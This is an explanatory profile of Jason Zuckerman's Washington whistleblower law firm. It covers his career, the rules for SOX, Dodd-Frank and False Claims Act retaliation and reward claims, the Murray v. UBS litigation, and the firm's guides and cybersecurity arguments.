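# Zuckerman Law: Jason Zuckerman's whistleblower practice and what it offers AI company employees

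## Jason Zuckerman's career and the founding of the firm

Zuckerman Law is a small law firm in Washington, DC, that represents whistleblowers, who are usually employees reporting fraud, safety hazards or other wrongdoing they have seen from the inside. Jason Zuckerman, an employment lawyer, founded the firm and is its principal. His entry in Martindale-Hubbell's lawyer directory, *Jason Mark Zuckerman*, lists the firm's formal name as Law Office of Jason M. Zuckerman PLLC. The firm divides its whistleblower work into retaliation claims and reward claims.

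A retaliation claim is a worker's legal claim that an employer punished them for reporting wrongdoing. The worker seeks a remedy from the employer, such as getting the job back or recovering lost pay. A reward claim is a whistleblower's claim to a share of the money the government recovers because of their information. The whistleblower need not have been punished, but receives nothing until the government collects. For example, an accountant fired for questioning her company's books may win a retaliation claim even if no regulator ever acts. If she also takes her evidence to a regulator, she may have a reward claim too. An outside analyst who sends a regulator proof of fraud in the same books can seek only a reward, because the analyst has no job there to lose.

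Zuckerman has worked with three federal laws throughout his career. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 (SOX) bars public companies from retaliating against workers who report certain types of fraud or violations of Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rules. The SEC regulates US securities markets. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 created whistleblower reward programs at the SEC and at the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees derivatives markets, and gave whistleblowers another legal claim against retaliation. The False Claims Act prohibits defrauding the federal government. It lets private people sue on the government's behalf and share the money recovered, in what is called a qui tam suit.

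### Early career

Zuckerman graduated from Georgetown University in 1996 and from the University of Virginia School of Law in 2000. He was admitted to practice in Virginia in 2000, the District of Columbia in 2001 and Maryland in 2007. According to Best Lawyers' *Jason Zuckerman*, a profile in a peer-rated directory, he worked first at a national law firm, then as a principal at The Employment Law Group in Washington, and then at the US Office of Special Counsel, a federal agency. The profile does not name the national firm or give dates for these jobs.

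Early in his career, Zuckerman gave guidance to employers as well as to lawyers representing employees. His biography on the firm's website, *Leading Whistleblower Attorney*, lists a 2004 article on minimizing the risk of whistleblower claims and several talks between 2004 and 2006 to the D.C. Chamber of Commerce's program for employers. Over the same years, he also taught other lawyers how to bring whistleblower cases for employees. By 2007 most of his published work took the employee's side, although in January of that year he still offered companies six steps for limiting their liability under SOX.

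### Four early rulings

Zuckerman's professional profiles credit him with four rulings from the US Department of Labor, which hears retaliation complaints under SOX and several safety laws. An administrative law judge decides these cases, and the department's Administrative Review Board hears appeals. All four rulings predate Zuckerman Law. They resolved points of law or procedure in the whistleblower's favor, but none is a final judgment that the employer had broken the law.

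In the earliest, the U.S. Department of Labor case *Penesso v. LCC International, Inc* (2005), an American working in Italy, Marc Penesso, alleged that he had reported improper financial dealings at a Virginia company's Italian subsidiary, and that the company then demoted him and denied him his 2003 commissions. The company argued that SOX does not apply outside the United States. Judge Jeffrey Tureck acknowledged two earlier decisions that said so, but found the facts of this case materially different. Penesso was a US citizen, he had made much of his report at the Virginia headquarters, and the company admitted making at least one of the disputed decisions in the United States. Tureck held that the case therefore had a "substantial nexus" to the country and let it proceed. The order names no lawyers, so this account of Zuckerman's role relies on his own biography, which calls it the first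 SOX case to survive summary judgment (an attempt to end a case before trial) on this issue.

Later decisions have largely undermined *Penesso*. In December 2011 the Administrative Review Board held, by three votes to two, that the SOX whistleblower provision does not apply abroad, even though the alleged decision to retaliate in that case had been made in the United States, according to Littler Mendelson (2012), a law firm that represents employers. In June 2025 a federal court in Washington held that an employee who lived and worked abroad cannot bring a domestic claim under the statute, according to Proskauer (2025), which also defends employers.

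*Leznik* is more useful to a worker today. Ellen Leznik, an in-house lawyer at the drug company Nektar Therapeutics, raised concerns about its accounting controls, its contracts and a secretive project to develop a generic version of Lipitor, which belonged to Nektar's partner Pfizer. Nektar fired her in February 2005, two weeks after she reported what she believed was a breach of the company's ethics code. The company argued that she had only been doing her job, and that the law protects only people who step outside their duties to report. Judge William Dorsey called this argument "untenable as a matter of law" in the U.S. Department of Labor's *Leznik v. Nektar Therapeutics, Inc* (2007). He reasoned that SOX contains no exception for job duties, and that the employees best placed to notice fraud are often those whose job is to look for it.

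Dorsey also rejected Nektar's argument that SOX protects only specific allegations of shareholder fraud. A worker's reasonable belief that the company was breaching SEC rules on internal accounting controls could be enough, even without an allegation of fraud. Zuckerman's biography states the opposite, that the ruling *limited* protection to disclosures about shareholder fraud. This is almost certainly a dropped "not", since the biography presents the ruling as a victory and his former firm summarizes it correctly in The Employment Law Group's *Leznik v. Nektar Therepeutics, Inc*. The error would discourage people who rely on the biography from making reports that Dorsey found the act to cover.

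The third point in *Leznik* was personal liability. SOX allows claims against individual managers as well as companies. Dorsey held that a worker must show that the manager actually knew or believed she had made a protected report, took a material part in the decision to punish her, and acted at least partly because of the report, but need not prove malice. Under that test, Dorsey let the claims against Nektar's general counsel and Leznik's supervisor go to trial but dismissed those against the chief executive, who had only said "okay" when told of the firing, and the head of human resources, who had only carried it out.

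In *Fernandez v. Navistar International Corp* (2009), U.S. Department of Labor judge Larry Merck ordered Navistar, a truck maker, to produce a report that the law firm Sidley Austin had written for the company's audit committee. Luis Fernandez, who said that Navistar had retaliated against him for raising accounting problems, had sought the report, which examined why the company restated its accounts for 2003, 2004 and most of 2005. Merck accepted that the report was privileged, both as legal advice and as material prepared for litigation. But Navistar had given it to the SEC, which was investigating the company, and Merck held that giving a document to an adversary waives both protections, even under a confidentiality agreement. He gave Navistar thirty days to produce the report, for use only in that case.

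Merck's reasoning was contestable, because the federal appeals court for the region had not ruled on the question and one local court had reached the opposite result on similar facts. He followed the majority of courts elsewhere. The ruling still helps whistleblowers considerably, since a company's own investigation can show that a worker's concerns were reasonable. The Employment Law Group's *Fernandez v. Navistar* lists the case among that firm's client matters.

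Of the four decisions, only the U.S. Department of Labor's *Smith v. Duke Energy Carolinas, LLC* (2012) names Zuckerman, who represented the worker while at The Employment Law Group. William Smith lost his job at a nuclear plant in South Carolina after reporting that a coworker had falsified safety records. He sued under the Energy Reorganization Act, which protects nuclear workers, and lost before an administrative law judge. The Administrative Review Board reversed that decision on June 20, 2012. The Employment Law Group's *Smith v. Duke Energy Carolinas LLC* recounts that the Board held Smith's report was a contributing factor in his firing, meaning that it had played some part.

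Smith still did not win his case. An employer can escape liability by proving, to a high standard, that it would have done the same thing without the report, and Smith's employers proved it. According to the U.S. Department of Labor's *USDOL/OALJ Nuclear and Environmental Whistleblower Digest*, the main evidence was that the employers had stressed the accuracy of fire-watch logs and had given the same discipline to coworkers who had reported nothing. The department dismissed Smith's complaint, and he challenged the dismissal in a federal appeals court, where Judge Barbara Milano Keenan set out this history. Zuckerman's Super Lawyers profile, *Whistleblower Lawyer Jason Zuckerman*, cites the 2012 ruling on causation but omits the dismissal.

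### The D.C. amendments and the SEC's reward rules

While in private practice, Zuckerman also drafted portions of the 2009 amendments to the D.C. Whistleblower Protection Act and testified at a hearing about them, according to Zuckerman Law. The Act covers people who work for the District of Columbia's government. His biography does not specify which portions he drafted. It calls the amended Act the strongest law of its kind at the state level, and in a 2011 article listed on the firm's site, he and Scott Oswald called it "the gold standard". Both assessments come from someone who helped draft the law, and other lawyers may rank the statutes differently.

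In 2011, the SEC was still writing rules for the whistleblower payments that Dodd-Frank required. The biography says that Zuckerman led a coalition of whistleblower advocates in meetings with the SEC's chairman, two other commissioners and senior staff. One request was for rules that would stop companies from using confidentiality agreements to discourage workers from talking to the SEC. Employers commonly have workers sign these agreements when they join or accept severance pay, and a worker who reads one literally may conclude that talking to the SEC would break it.

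The SEC adopted its final rules in May 2011. Rule 21F-17 forbids any action to impede someone from communicating directly with SEC staff about a possible securities violation. This includes enforcing, or threatening to enforce, a confidentiality agreement, with an exception for certain information covered by a lawyer's duty to a client. A company may still forbid workers to share confidential information with competitors or the press, but it may not use the agreement to keep them from going to the SEC. The rule matches what Zuckerman had asked for, but he claims only to have advocated it, and the match alone does not show how much his meetings influenced the SEC.

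### Government service

Zuckerman then moved to the US Office of Special Counsel (OSC), an independent agency that protects federal employees from reprisal and other improper personnel decisions and gives them a secure channel for reporting misconduct. It is unrelated to the special counsels who investigate presidents. Carolyn Lerner became its head in June 2011 (OSC, *Annual Report for Fiscal Year 2013*). By July 18, 2012, Zuckerman was her Senior Legal Advisor, according to *Jason Zuckerman* (2012), a speaker's note published by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission for one of its meetings.

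*Written Statement of Jason M. Zuckerman*, from that meeting, describes the OSC as short of money. Its caseload was growing more than four times faster than its budget. Retaliation made up nearly three quarters of that year's complaints about personnel practices, and his table shows an even larger share in the three years before. The OSC had also begun to ask more often for stays, which freeze a firing or suspension while it investigates, so that workers keep their jobs and pay instead of being compensated later for losing them. According to his biography, Zuckerman also oversaw a retaliation investigation that led to the removal of an inspector general, and he helped implement the Whistleblower Protection Enhancement Act of 2012, which strengthened the rights of federal employees.

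Also in 2012, according to his profiles, the Secretary of Labor appointed him to the Labor Department's Whistleblower Protection Advisory Committee. The committee recommends improvements to the whistleblower program run by the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). OSHA, best known for workplace safety, is also where workers first file SOX retaliation complaints.

### The firm's founding and staff

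The year Zuckerman opened his firm is undocumented. Washingtonian's *Jason Zuckerman* places the founding after his time at the OSC but gives no date, and neither does his own biography. He probably opened it between late 2012, when Congress passed the act he helped to implement, and early 2014. The firm's website carries a copy of the *Fernandez* order printed on February 9, 2014, which suggests the site was running by about then.

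Matthew Stock, who directs the firm's reward practice, came from a law firm that handled tax whistleblower cases. He is a lawyer, a certified public accountant and a certified fraud examiner, and he once audited companies for the accounting firm KPMG, according to Zuckerman Law. That training suits reward work, because the whistleblower's lawyer has to explain a fraud well enough for investigators to pursue it. Stock's joining date is also undocumented. The earliest trade article on his list, from May 2016, appears on Zuckerman's list too, so the two were probably working together by then.

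Zuckerman Law (2017) announced on March 6, 2017, that Eric Bachman had joined to lead its discrimination and retaliation practices. His title was Of Counsel, which is used for a senior lawyer who is neither a partner nor a junior associate. He had been Deputy Special Counsel at the OSC and, before that, lead counsel for the Justice Department in a hiring discrimination case against New York City that settled for about $100 million. The firm's profile on Best Law Firms lists that settlement among its team's achievements, though Bachman won it while working for the government. The profile also names a fourth lawyer, Dallas Hammer, who had represented cybersecurity whistleblowers.

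Bachman seems to have left later, but the date is uncertain. A Zuckerman Law team description that mentions honors from 2021 and 2022 includes Zuckerman, Stock and Hammer but not him. It is written for people seeking SEC awards, so the firm might have omitted a discrimination lawyer even if he still worked there.

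## How the firm's retaliation and reward cases work

### A retaliation claim under SOX

Trevor Murray's case against the Swiss bank UBS shows how a SOX retaliation claim works. Zuckerman filed a brief supporting Murray but did not represent him. Murray joined UBS in 2011 to research bonds backed by commercial mortgages. SEC rules required his reports to be independent of the bank's traders. In December 2011 and January 2012, he told his supervisor that two traders were pressing him to write reports that supported their business strategies. UBS fired him about a month after the second complaint, according to *Murray v. UBS Sec., LLC* (2025), a ruling by the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont.

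SOX covers employees of publicly traded companies and of subsidiaries whose results are included in those companies' accounts. In *Lawson v. FMR* (2014), the Supreme Court held that it also covers employees of private contractors, such as accounting firms, that work for a public company. It generally does not cover workers at private companies with no such tie to a public company.

According to Zuckerman Law's *Sarbanes-Oxley (SOX) Whistleblower Protection*, the worker must also reasonably believe that the reported conduct is mail, wire, bank or securities fraud, a violation of an SEC rule, or a violation of a federal law against defrauding shareholders. The worker can report it to a supervisor, someone at the company with authority to investigate, a federal agency or Congress, but the list does not include the press. Murray's complaint qualified because he told his supervisor about a suspected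 violation of SEC rules. A complaint that a product is dangerous does not qualify by itself, but it may if the worker reasonably believes that the company is misleading investors about the danger.

A worker has 180 days from the retaliation, or from learning of it, to file a complaint with OSHA, and missing that deadline usually ends the claim. If the Labor Department has not issued a final decision within 180 days of the filing, the worker may sue in federal district court, according to Littler's *Critical New Court Decision Limits Sarbanes-Oxley Claims*. The court hears the case afresh, and either side can ask for a jury.

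At Murray's trial, Judge Katherine Polk Failla told the jury that he had to prove that he had made a protected report, that UBS knew about it, that UBS took action against him, and that the report was a contributing factor in that action. He had to show only that each was more likely than not. If he succeeded, UBS could still use the defense that defeated William Smith's claim against Duke Energy, by proving with clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway. The comparison is with an otherwise identical employee who had reported nothing, according to the Supreme Court syllabus in Justia's *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2024).

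UBS said it had laid Murray off in a large round of job cuts after heavy losses. The jury did not accept this and awarded him $653,300 in back pay and $250,000 for non-economic harm, according to Proskauer's *Second Circuit SOX Whistleblower Claims Require Retaliatory Intent*. SOX also allows reinstatement, interest and legal fees, but not punitive damages. Claims Journal (2025) reported that Murray's legal bills came to $1.77 million, almost twice the verdict. Few workers could afford such a case if a winning plaintiff had to pay the lawyers out of the award.

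### The contributing-factor test after Murray v. UBS

UBS appealed, arguing that Murray also had to prove retaliatory intent. In July 2021 Zuckerman filed the *Amicus Curiae Brief of Senator Ron Wyden and Representative Jackie Speier*, which opposed this argument on behalf of the two members of Congress. Wyden and Speier (2021) accepted that evidence of intent could be relevant to almost any retaliation case, but objected to making the worker prove intent. They argued that Congress had considered the tests courts use in ordinary discrimination cases, rejected them for SOX, and instead given the worker a light burden and the employer a heavy one.

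The Second Circuit sided with UBS in 2022 and threw out the verdict, but the Supreme Court unanimously reversed on February 8, 2024. It held that an employer breaks the law by treating a worker worse because of a protected report, even if it bears the worker no ill will. The Court also reasoned that SOX already addresses an employer's motives by requiring the employer to explain itself once the worker has shown a link between the report and the treatment. Zuckerman's position therefore prevailed, but he had written his brief for the Second Circuit, which rejected that position. The justices had many other briefs, including one from Wyden and Senator Charles Grassley, and the outcome is not evidence that Zuckerman's brief influenced them.

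The Supreme Court left open whether Failla had correctly told the jury that a contributing factor is one that "tended to affect in any way" the decision to fire Murray. In February 2025 the Second Circuit held, 2–1, that this wording was too broad, and threw out the verdict again. Judge Michael Park reasoned that jurors might have found UBS liable because whistleblowing is the kind of thing that gets people fired, even if it had not led UBS to fire Murray. They might also have counted an effect on how UBS fired him rather than on whether it did. For example, a company that consults its lawyers before dismissing a whistleblower has changed its procedure because of the report, but its decision may be the same. Park held that the report must actually cause the firing or help to cause it.

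Judge Myrna Pérez dissented. She thought no reasonable juror would read the instruction that way, since both sides had argued only about whether UBS fired Murray because of his complaints. During deliberations, the jury had also asked the trial judge whose part in the decision counted, which suggested to Pérez that it was focused on the right question.

Although the two opinions reach different results, both accept that the report must have made the firing more likely but need not have been the main reason for it. The ruling will probably matter most to workers whose main evidence is timing. Park noted that federal employees, under a separate whistleblower law, can establish a contributing factor by showing that the official knew of the report and acted soon afterward, but he held that SOX requires more.

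Murray asked the Supreme Court to take the case again, arguing in *Murray v. UBS Securities Petition* (2025) that eight other federal appeals courts use the definition the Second Circuit had rejected. Park answered that none of the decisions Murray cited had considered whether the phrase was suitable for a jury. The Supreme Court denied the petition on November 24, 2025, according to SCOTUSblog's *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2025). A denial sets no precedent, so the stricter wording applies in New York, Connecticut and Vermont, while the looser wording still applies in the circuits that have adopted it. The exception is significant because the law concerns securities fraud and New York has so many banks and brokerages.

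Murray never collected on his verdict. A judge ordered a full retrial in February 2026 (Jarvis, *UBS Whistleblower To Get Full Retrial On Long-Running Case*, 2026). The next month, fourteen years after the firing, UBS told the court that it had reached a settlement in principle (Bloomberg Law, *UBS Settles With Ex-Strategist Who Claimed to Be Whistleblower*, 2026).

### Dodd-Frank and the need to tell the SEC

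Dodd-Frank's retaliation claim is better for workers than SOX's. The worker can go straight to federal court without filing at OSHA, has at least three years to sue instead of 180 days, and can recover double back pay. Doubling the back pay in an award the size of Murray's would add $653,300.

In *Digital Realty v. Somers* (2018), however, the Supreme Court limited this claim to people who had reported to the SEC. Paul Somers, a vice president at the real estate company Digital Realty, had told senior managers about suspected securities violations but had not told the SEC before the company fired him. Dodd-Frank defines a whistleblower as someone who provides information to the SEC, and the Court unanimously applied that definition to the retaliation claim. Grassley had argued in *Brief of Senator Charles Grassley as Amicus Curiae in Support of Respondent* that Dodd-Frank was meant to reinforce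 SOX by protecting internal whistleblowers, as other major whistleblower laws do.

The ruling penalizes workers who give their employer the first chance to fix a problem. If the company fires them before they contact the SEC, they can still bring a SOX claim but not a Dodd-Frank one. A worker can also lose both claims, as a compliance officer at Sezzle did in September 2025. She said she had reported suspected violations of financial crime laws to the company. A federal court in Colorado dismissed her SOX claim because she had not submitted it to OSHA, and her Dodd-Frank claim because she had not given the SEC information while employed, according to Proskauer's *Colorado Federal Court Dismisses SOX and Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Claims*.

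### Rewards from the SEC

The SEC pays a reward when a whistleblower's original information leads to an enforcement action with sanctions of more than $1 million. The reward is between 10 and 30 percent of the money collected, according to Zuckerman Law's *Experienced and Effective SEC Whistleblower Lawyers*. If the SEC orders a company to pay $10 million but collects only $2 million, the reward is between $200,000 and $600,000.

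Within that range, the SEC pays more for significant information and for continued help with the investigation. It pays less if the whistleblower delayed unreasonably or took part in the violation. A whistleblower with a lawyer can file anonymously. In some cases the SEC does not learn the person's name until it decides on the award, and it does not publish the name even then. Someone who files without following the required procedure can sometimes correct the mistake, but may have only 30 days after learning of the rules to do so.

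Most tips don't lead to an award. The SEC received 24,980 tips in the 2024 fiscal year and paid $255 million in awards, and the firm acknowledges that the agency can pursue only a fraction of the tips it receives. The firm also tells potential clients that the SEC is more likely to act on a strong submission from a law firm with a successful record. That is plausible, but the SEC guidance it quotes mentions only whether the tip is specific, credible, timely and backed by documents. A good lawyer can help with all of these, and that is a better reason to hire one than the firm's reputation.

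The firm's yearly totals for SEC whistleblower awards are worth checking against the SEC's own reports. The firm gives the fiscal 2023 total as $279 million, but that was the size of a single award in May 2023. Its table lists another award of $104 million that August, so the true total was at least $383 million.

The firm handles claims for similar rewards from the CFTC, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) and the Treasury Department's anti-money-laundering program, which also covers violations of US sanctions.

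### Suits under the False Claims Act

In a qui tam case, the whistleblower, known as the relator, files a lawsuit instead of a tip. The relator files the complaint under seal, which keeps it secret even from the company, and serves it only on the government. The government has 60 days, often extended, to investigate and decide whether to take over the case. If it declines, the relator may continue the case alone. A company found liable owes three times the government's losses plus penalties.

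The relator's control of the case has limits, as Judge Don Willett explained in *United States ex rel. Jackson v. Ventavia Research Group*. Brook Jackson had worked for a company that ran sites for Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine trials, and she sued over the trials' scientific integrity. The government first declined to join the case, then later sought to have it dismissed, arguing that it lacked merit and conflicted with public health policy. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, upheld the dismissal on November 13, 2026.

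The False Claims Act normally gives the relator 15 to 25 percent of the recovery if the government takes over the case, and 25 to 30 percent if it does not. Zuckerman's Super Lawyers profile lists a qui tam case, handled with other lawyers, that settled for about $58 million. At those rates, the relator would receive $8.7 million to $14.5 million if the government took over the case, and $14.5 million to $17.4 million if it did not. These figures are only an illustration. The profile does not give the client's actual share, whether the government took over the case, or when it settled.

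Workers who suffer retaliation for trying to stop fraud against the government have a separate claim under the same act. They have three years to sue in federal court and can get their job back, along with double back pay and legal fees. An internal report can be enough, even without a qui tam suit. But the claim must meet its own legal requirements. Jackson brought one against her employer, and Willett's court upheld its dismissal too, because she had not alleged facts that met those requirements.

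Qui tam suits also face a constitutional challenge. In 2024 a federal judge in Florida ruled that they violate the Appointments Clause, which governs the appointment of federal officers, because relators exercise government power without being properly appointed. The Eleventh Circuit, which covers Florida, Georgia and Alabama, unanimously set that ruling aside on September 1, 2026, according to Morgan Lewis' *Eleventh Circuit Rejects One Constitutional Challenge but Leaves Open Questions* (2026). The court held that relators are not officers because they hold no continuing position, as Seyfarth's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds Constitutionality of False Claims Act Qui Tam Provisions* (2026) explains. Four other appeals courts had already rejected similar challenges.

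For now, whistleblowers can continue to file qui tam suits, but the dispute over whether the suits are constitutional continues. The Eleventh Circuit sent the case back for the trial judge to consider whether such suits take away powers that the Constitution gives the president. Other challenges were pending in the Third and Fifth Circuits that September, according to Dinsmore's *In Zafirov, 11th Circuit Upholds FCA Qui Tam Provisions Under Appointments Clause*. The Third Circuit case involves a $1.64 billion jury verdict against the drug company Janssen. Three Supreme Court justices have expressed doubts about qui tam suits, according to National Law Review's *The Third Circuit Joins the FCA Constitutionality Debate* (2026). Ropes & Gray's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds Constitutionality of FCA's Qui Tam Provisions* (2026) predicts that the Eleventh Circuit's decision will delay a Supreme Court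 ruling because the appeals courts still agree.

### The firm's results

In January 2026 Zuckerman Law stated on its home page that it had recovered more than $15 million for SOX whistleblowers. On an undated page, the firm credits Zuckerman with more than ten SOX settlements above $1 million, including two above $4 million. Those settlements would total more than $17 million, which is consistent with the home page, but they may include cases from his previous firm.

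In October 2025, Zuckerman Law's *Top-Rated SEC Whistleblower Law Firm Representing Whistleblowers Nationwide* claimed that the firm had won awards for seven whistleblowers and that its clients had helped stop more than $1 billion in Ponzi schemes and other investment frauds. The $1 billion is the size of the schemes, not the amount the SEC recovered or the amount clients received, which the firm puts only at "millions of dollars".

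Outsiders cannot verify most of this. The SEC removes identifying details from its public award orders to protect whistleblowers, so a reader cannot match an order to the firm's clients. The firm points out that the SEC praised its clients' "significant assistance" in these orders, but the firm also quotes SEC announcements that give similar praise to other whistleblowers. The settlements are hard to check too, because the firm gives totals without naming the clients or employers. This secrecy protects clients and does not suggest that the figures are false.

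Court rulings would be easier to check, but Zuckerman's Super Lawyers profile lists no dated decision, won or lost, from the years since the firm was founded. The firm also warns that its website omits some of Zuckerman's results, so the absence of losses there is little evidence of how often clients lose.

Early settlements may explain much of the gap. Several client testimonials on the firm's site describe negotiated outcomes, and one client credits Zuckerman with "avoiding years of potential litigation". Another, a chief financial officer whose company put him on leave after he reported the chief executive to the board, writes that the dispute ended in two weeks. The firm chose these testimonials and cautions that they may not be representative.

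## The firm's guides, blog and policy campaigns

Most of the firm's cases end out of public view, but it publishes a great deal that readers can check against the law. Its free guides and articles explain whistleblower law to people who may need it and also bring in clients.

### The guide to SEC rewards

Zuckerman Law's *SEC Whistleblower Program* (2017) is a free question-and-answer guide for people thinking of sending the SEC a tip. The firm released it on May 22, 2017, and its press release, *SEC Whistleblower Attorneys Release eBook SEC Whistleblower Program* (2017), credits Zuckerman and Stock with writing it.

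Some of its most useful pages are for people who assume they cannot collect a reward. Compliance officers, internal auditors and directors generally cannot, but Zuckerman and Stock explain three exceptions. The first covers a tip needed to prevent substantial financial harm to the company or its investors. The second applies when the company is obstructing an investigation, for example by destroying documents. The third applies once 120 days have passed since the person reported the problem to a supervisor or a senior officer such as the chief legal officer. Zuckerman and Stock advise making that report by email because the whistleblower may later have to prove its date.

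The firm advises most other people to report quickly, because someone else may report the same fraud first. The SEC also reduced about 20 percent of the awards it made through 2015 because the whistleblower had waited too long. A worker who tells the company first can still go to the SEC within 120 days and be treated as having reported on the earlier date. The SEC may also pay more to someone who used the company's own reporting channels.

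Defenders of rewards usually cite these rules to answer the main objection, that rewards tempt employees to bypass their company's compliance staff and go straight to the government. The firm defended the program in a 2017 Forbes column, *One Billion Reasons Why The SEC Whistleblower-Reward Program Is Effective*. The rules only partly answer the objection, because most workers can skip the internal report and still qualify for a reward. Since *Digital Realty* in 2018, workers have also had to contact the SEC early to have Dodd-Frank's protection. The 2017 guide predates that ruling and describes the appeals courts as split on the question. Anyone still using that edition could follow its advice to consider reporting internally first without realizing that they lack Dodd-Frank's protection until they contact the SEC.

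Zuckerman and Stock recommend that whistleblowers walk the SEC through one example of the fraud and explain why it matters to investors. They advise workers, drawing on a California federal ruling, to take only documents that relate to the violation and that they can access in their ordinary duties. Copying files indiscriminately may expose a worker to a lawsuit, and the SEC does not want material covered by the company's attorney-client privilege. A whistleblower who wants to stay anonymous signs a declaration under penalty of perjury, and the lawyer keeps it on file instead of sending it to the SEC.

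The guide has one error that could raise false hopes. It first describes the reward, correctly, as based on the money collected, but later describes it as based on the sanctions imposed, which can be much larger.

The guide also gives figures showing how rare awards were. By 2017 the SEC had received more than 18,000 tips and rewarded 42 people, about one for every 430 tips, although some tips were still under review. On another page, *Why Hire an SEC Whistleblower Lawyer*, the firm treats the small number of awards as a reason to hire experienced counsel. The guide includes a section on why to choose Zuckerman Law and a claim, made without evidence, that the firm has filed tips months before other firms could even assess them. The advice to hire a lawyer helps the firm get clients, but it also has a legal basis, since the SEC accepts anonymous tips only through a lawyer.

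### The SOX guide and the blog

The firm released a second free guide, *Sarbanes-Oxley Whistleblower Protection: Robust Protection for Corporate Whistleblowers*, in July 2017, on the fifteenth anniversary of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Zuckerman Law's *Whistleblower Law Firm Publishes Sarbanes-Oxley Whistleblower Guide on 15th Anniversary of Sarbanes-Oxley* describes the guide as a summary of the law with practical tips from more than a decade of litigation. The announcement appears beside the firm's phone number and an offer of a free consultation.

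Workplace Fairness' *Sarbanes Oxley Whistleblower Protection Law at 15 Years*, on a website about employees' rights, pointed readers to the firm's SOX guide. The Practising Law Institute, which trains lawyers, had Stock as a guest on a podcast about SEC tips. Zuckerman's work for the American Bar Association is better evidence of his standing among lawyers. By 2015 he had contributed to its annual SOX update for eleven years, according to Zuckerman Law's *SOX Whistleblower Lawyer Jason Zuckerman Co-Authors Updated ABA Paper*. His co-authors that year included employers' lawyers from Littler Mendelson and Proskauer, who would have had reason to object to a one-sided account.

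The firm's Whistleblower Protection Law and SEC Whistleblower Awards Blog is more partisan. It covers new rulings, awards and agency policies, usually in short posts. Many headlines in one long list of the firm's posts and articles on SOX announce a whistleblower's victory or a press quotation from one of the firm's lawyers, and none announces a whistleblower's defeat in court. The list is useful for finding favorable rulings, but it would lead a worker to overestimate their chances.

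### Whether SOX has kept its promise

The firm's longer articles can be more critical. In *15 Years Of SOX*, Zuckerman and Stock (2017) argued that the act had become a potent weapon in court but had not ended retaliation. The article appeared in Law360, a legal news service, on August 2, 2017.

They cite three jury verdicts as evidence of success. The largest awarded $11 million to Sanford Wadler, a former lawyer for the laboratory supplier Bio-Rad who had reported possible foreign bribery. That example became weaker in 2019, when the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held that the trial judge had misstated the law to the jury on Wadler's SOX claim. The case settled after the court sent it back.

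Zuckerman and Stock's main complaint is that OSHA has too few investigators. Several Wells Fargo employees filed SOX complaints after objecting to fake customer accounts, years before regulators fined the bank in 2016. One branch manager lost her job in September 2011, and OSHA did not order her reinstatement until July 2017. Zuckerman and Stock contend that a better-funded OSHA could have stopped the scheme years earlier. That is possible but uncertain, because OSHA investigates the retaliation and has no power over a bank's sales practices. It would have had to alert another regulator, which would then have had to act.

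They also feared that the Labor Department's Administrative Review Board would return to a narrow reading of SOX. Under President George W. Bush, the Board had required a worker's report to relate "definitively and specifically" to a listed type of fraud. In *Sylvester v. Parexel* (2011), it dropped that test and asked only whether the worker reasonably believed that a violation had happened or was likely. Federal appeals courts were still using the reasonable-belief test in 2019 and 2020, so the worst of those fears had not come true in the courts. Workers have still lost under the easier test, and complaints about computer systems show why.

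### From a security flaw to a securities violation

An engineer fired for reporting a security flaw has to rely on a law written for something else. In June 2016, when no retaliation law dealt directly with cybersecurity, Zuckerman Law published *Cybersecurity Whistleblowing* in a journal for security professionals. The article argued that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act (SOX) could often cover such reports.

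In April 2017, Zuckerman Law's *Sarbanes-Oxley Whistleblower Defeats Motion to Dismiss* discussed a ruling in the case of Carolina Thomas, an accountant at a subsidiary of the security company Tyco. Another lawyer, Raymond Fay, represented her. Thomas's team checked each month that the company's consolidated figures matched its ledgers. Tyco moved the check to a new system in 2013, and Thomas reported that one analyst could both submit the results and control the records of who had approved them. The spreadsheets had no passwords. She warned that someone could alter a file to hide a mismatch and "nobody would ever notice it", according to Marra (2019) in *Thomas v. Tyco Int'l Mgmt. Co*. Tyco fired her in May 2014.

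The firm applies the reasonable-belief test to the SEC's rules on internal controls. Section 404 of SOX and those rules require management to assess the company's internal controls over financial reporting and disclose any material weakness. Those controls include the security of the data behind the accounts, because figures that someone can secretly change are not reliable. A worker who reports poor data security may therefore be reporting a weakness that the company should have assessed and disclosed to investors.

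Judge Kenneth Marra of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida accepted this reasoning in his 2017 *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss*. He listed data security, approvals and the separation of duties among the controls that keep financial reports accurate. Proskauer, writing for employers on JD Supra, also read the order to mean that complaints about data security can qualify for protection.

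But the firm's article goes further than the order, stating without qualification in one heading that SOX protects disclosures about inadequate information security controls. Marra was considering only the security of a process for checking financial data, and at that stage he had to assume that Thomas's allegations were true. The article also reports that Tyco's reason for firing her, improper access to a colleague's records, "was determined to be unfounded". That was Thomas's own allegation, and Tyco was still disputing it in 2019. That year Marra found a jury could conclude that Thomas had reasonably believed she was reporting a violation, but he dismissed her retaliation claim on other grounds.

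The SEC's rule is also narrower than the heading suggests. When the agency defined internal controls in 2003, it limited the definition to financial reporting, though some commenters wanted it to cover the management of business risks in general. A flaw that lets an intruder steal customers' photographs does not make the company's financial reports unreliable, though it may be serious.

The hardest case for the firm's argument is *Thomas Reilly v. GlaxoSmithKline LLC* (Chagares, 2020), decided by the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware. Reilly had worked in the drug company's computer department for sixteen years. He complained that a change to the company's servers had made them unstable and that some users had more access than company policy allowed. The servers ran financial as well as manufacturing software, and he warned the chief executive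 of possible "financial data irregularities". He also argued that the company should have disclosed the problems in its annual report.

The court held that SOX did not protect these complaints, calling them disagreements about routine computer issues. Reilly's manager had put him in charge of fixing both problems, which made it hard to believe that the manager was covering up a fraud. The company had also told investors that failures or misuse of its computer systems could harm the business. Reilly had asserted in his brief that SOX protects disclosures about deficient information security controls, in almost the same words Zuckerman Law uses to summarize the Tyco ruling for potential clients. Chagares wrote that such an assertion, "without more", was not enough. The opinion does not mention the firm, and Reilly may have taken the wording from elsewhere.

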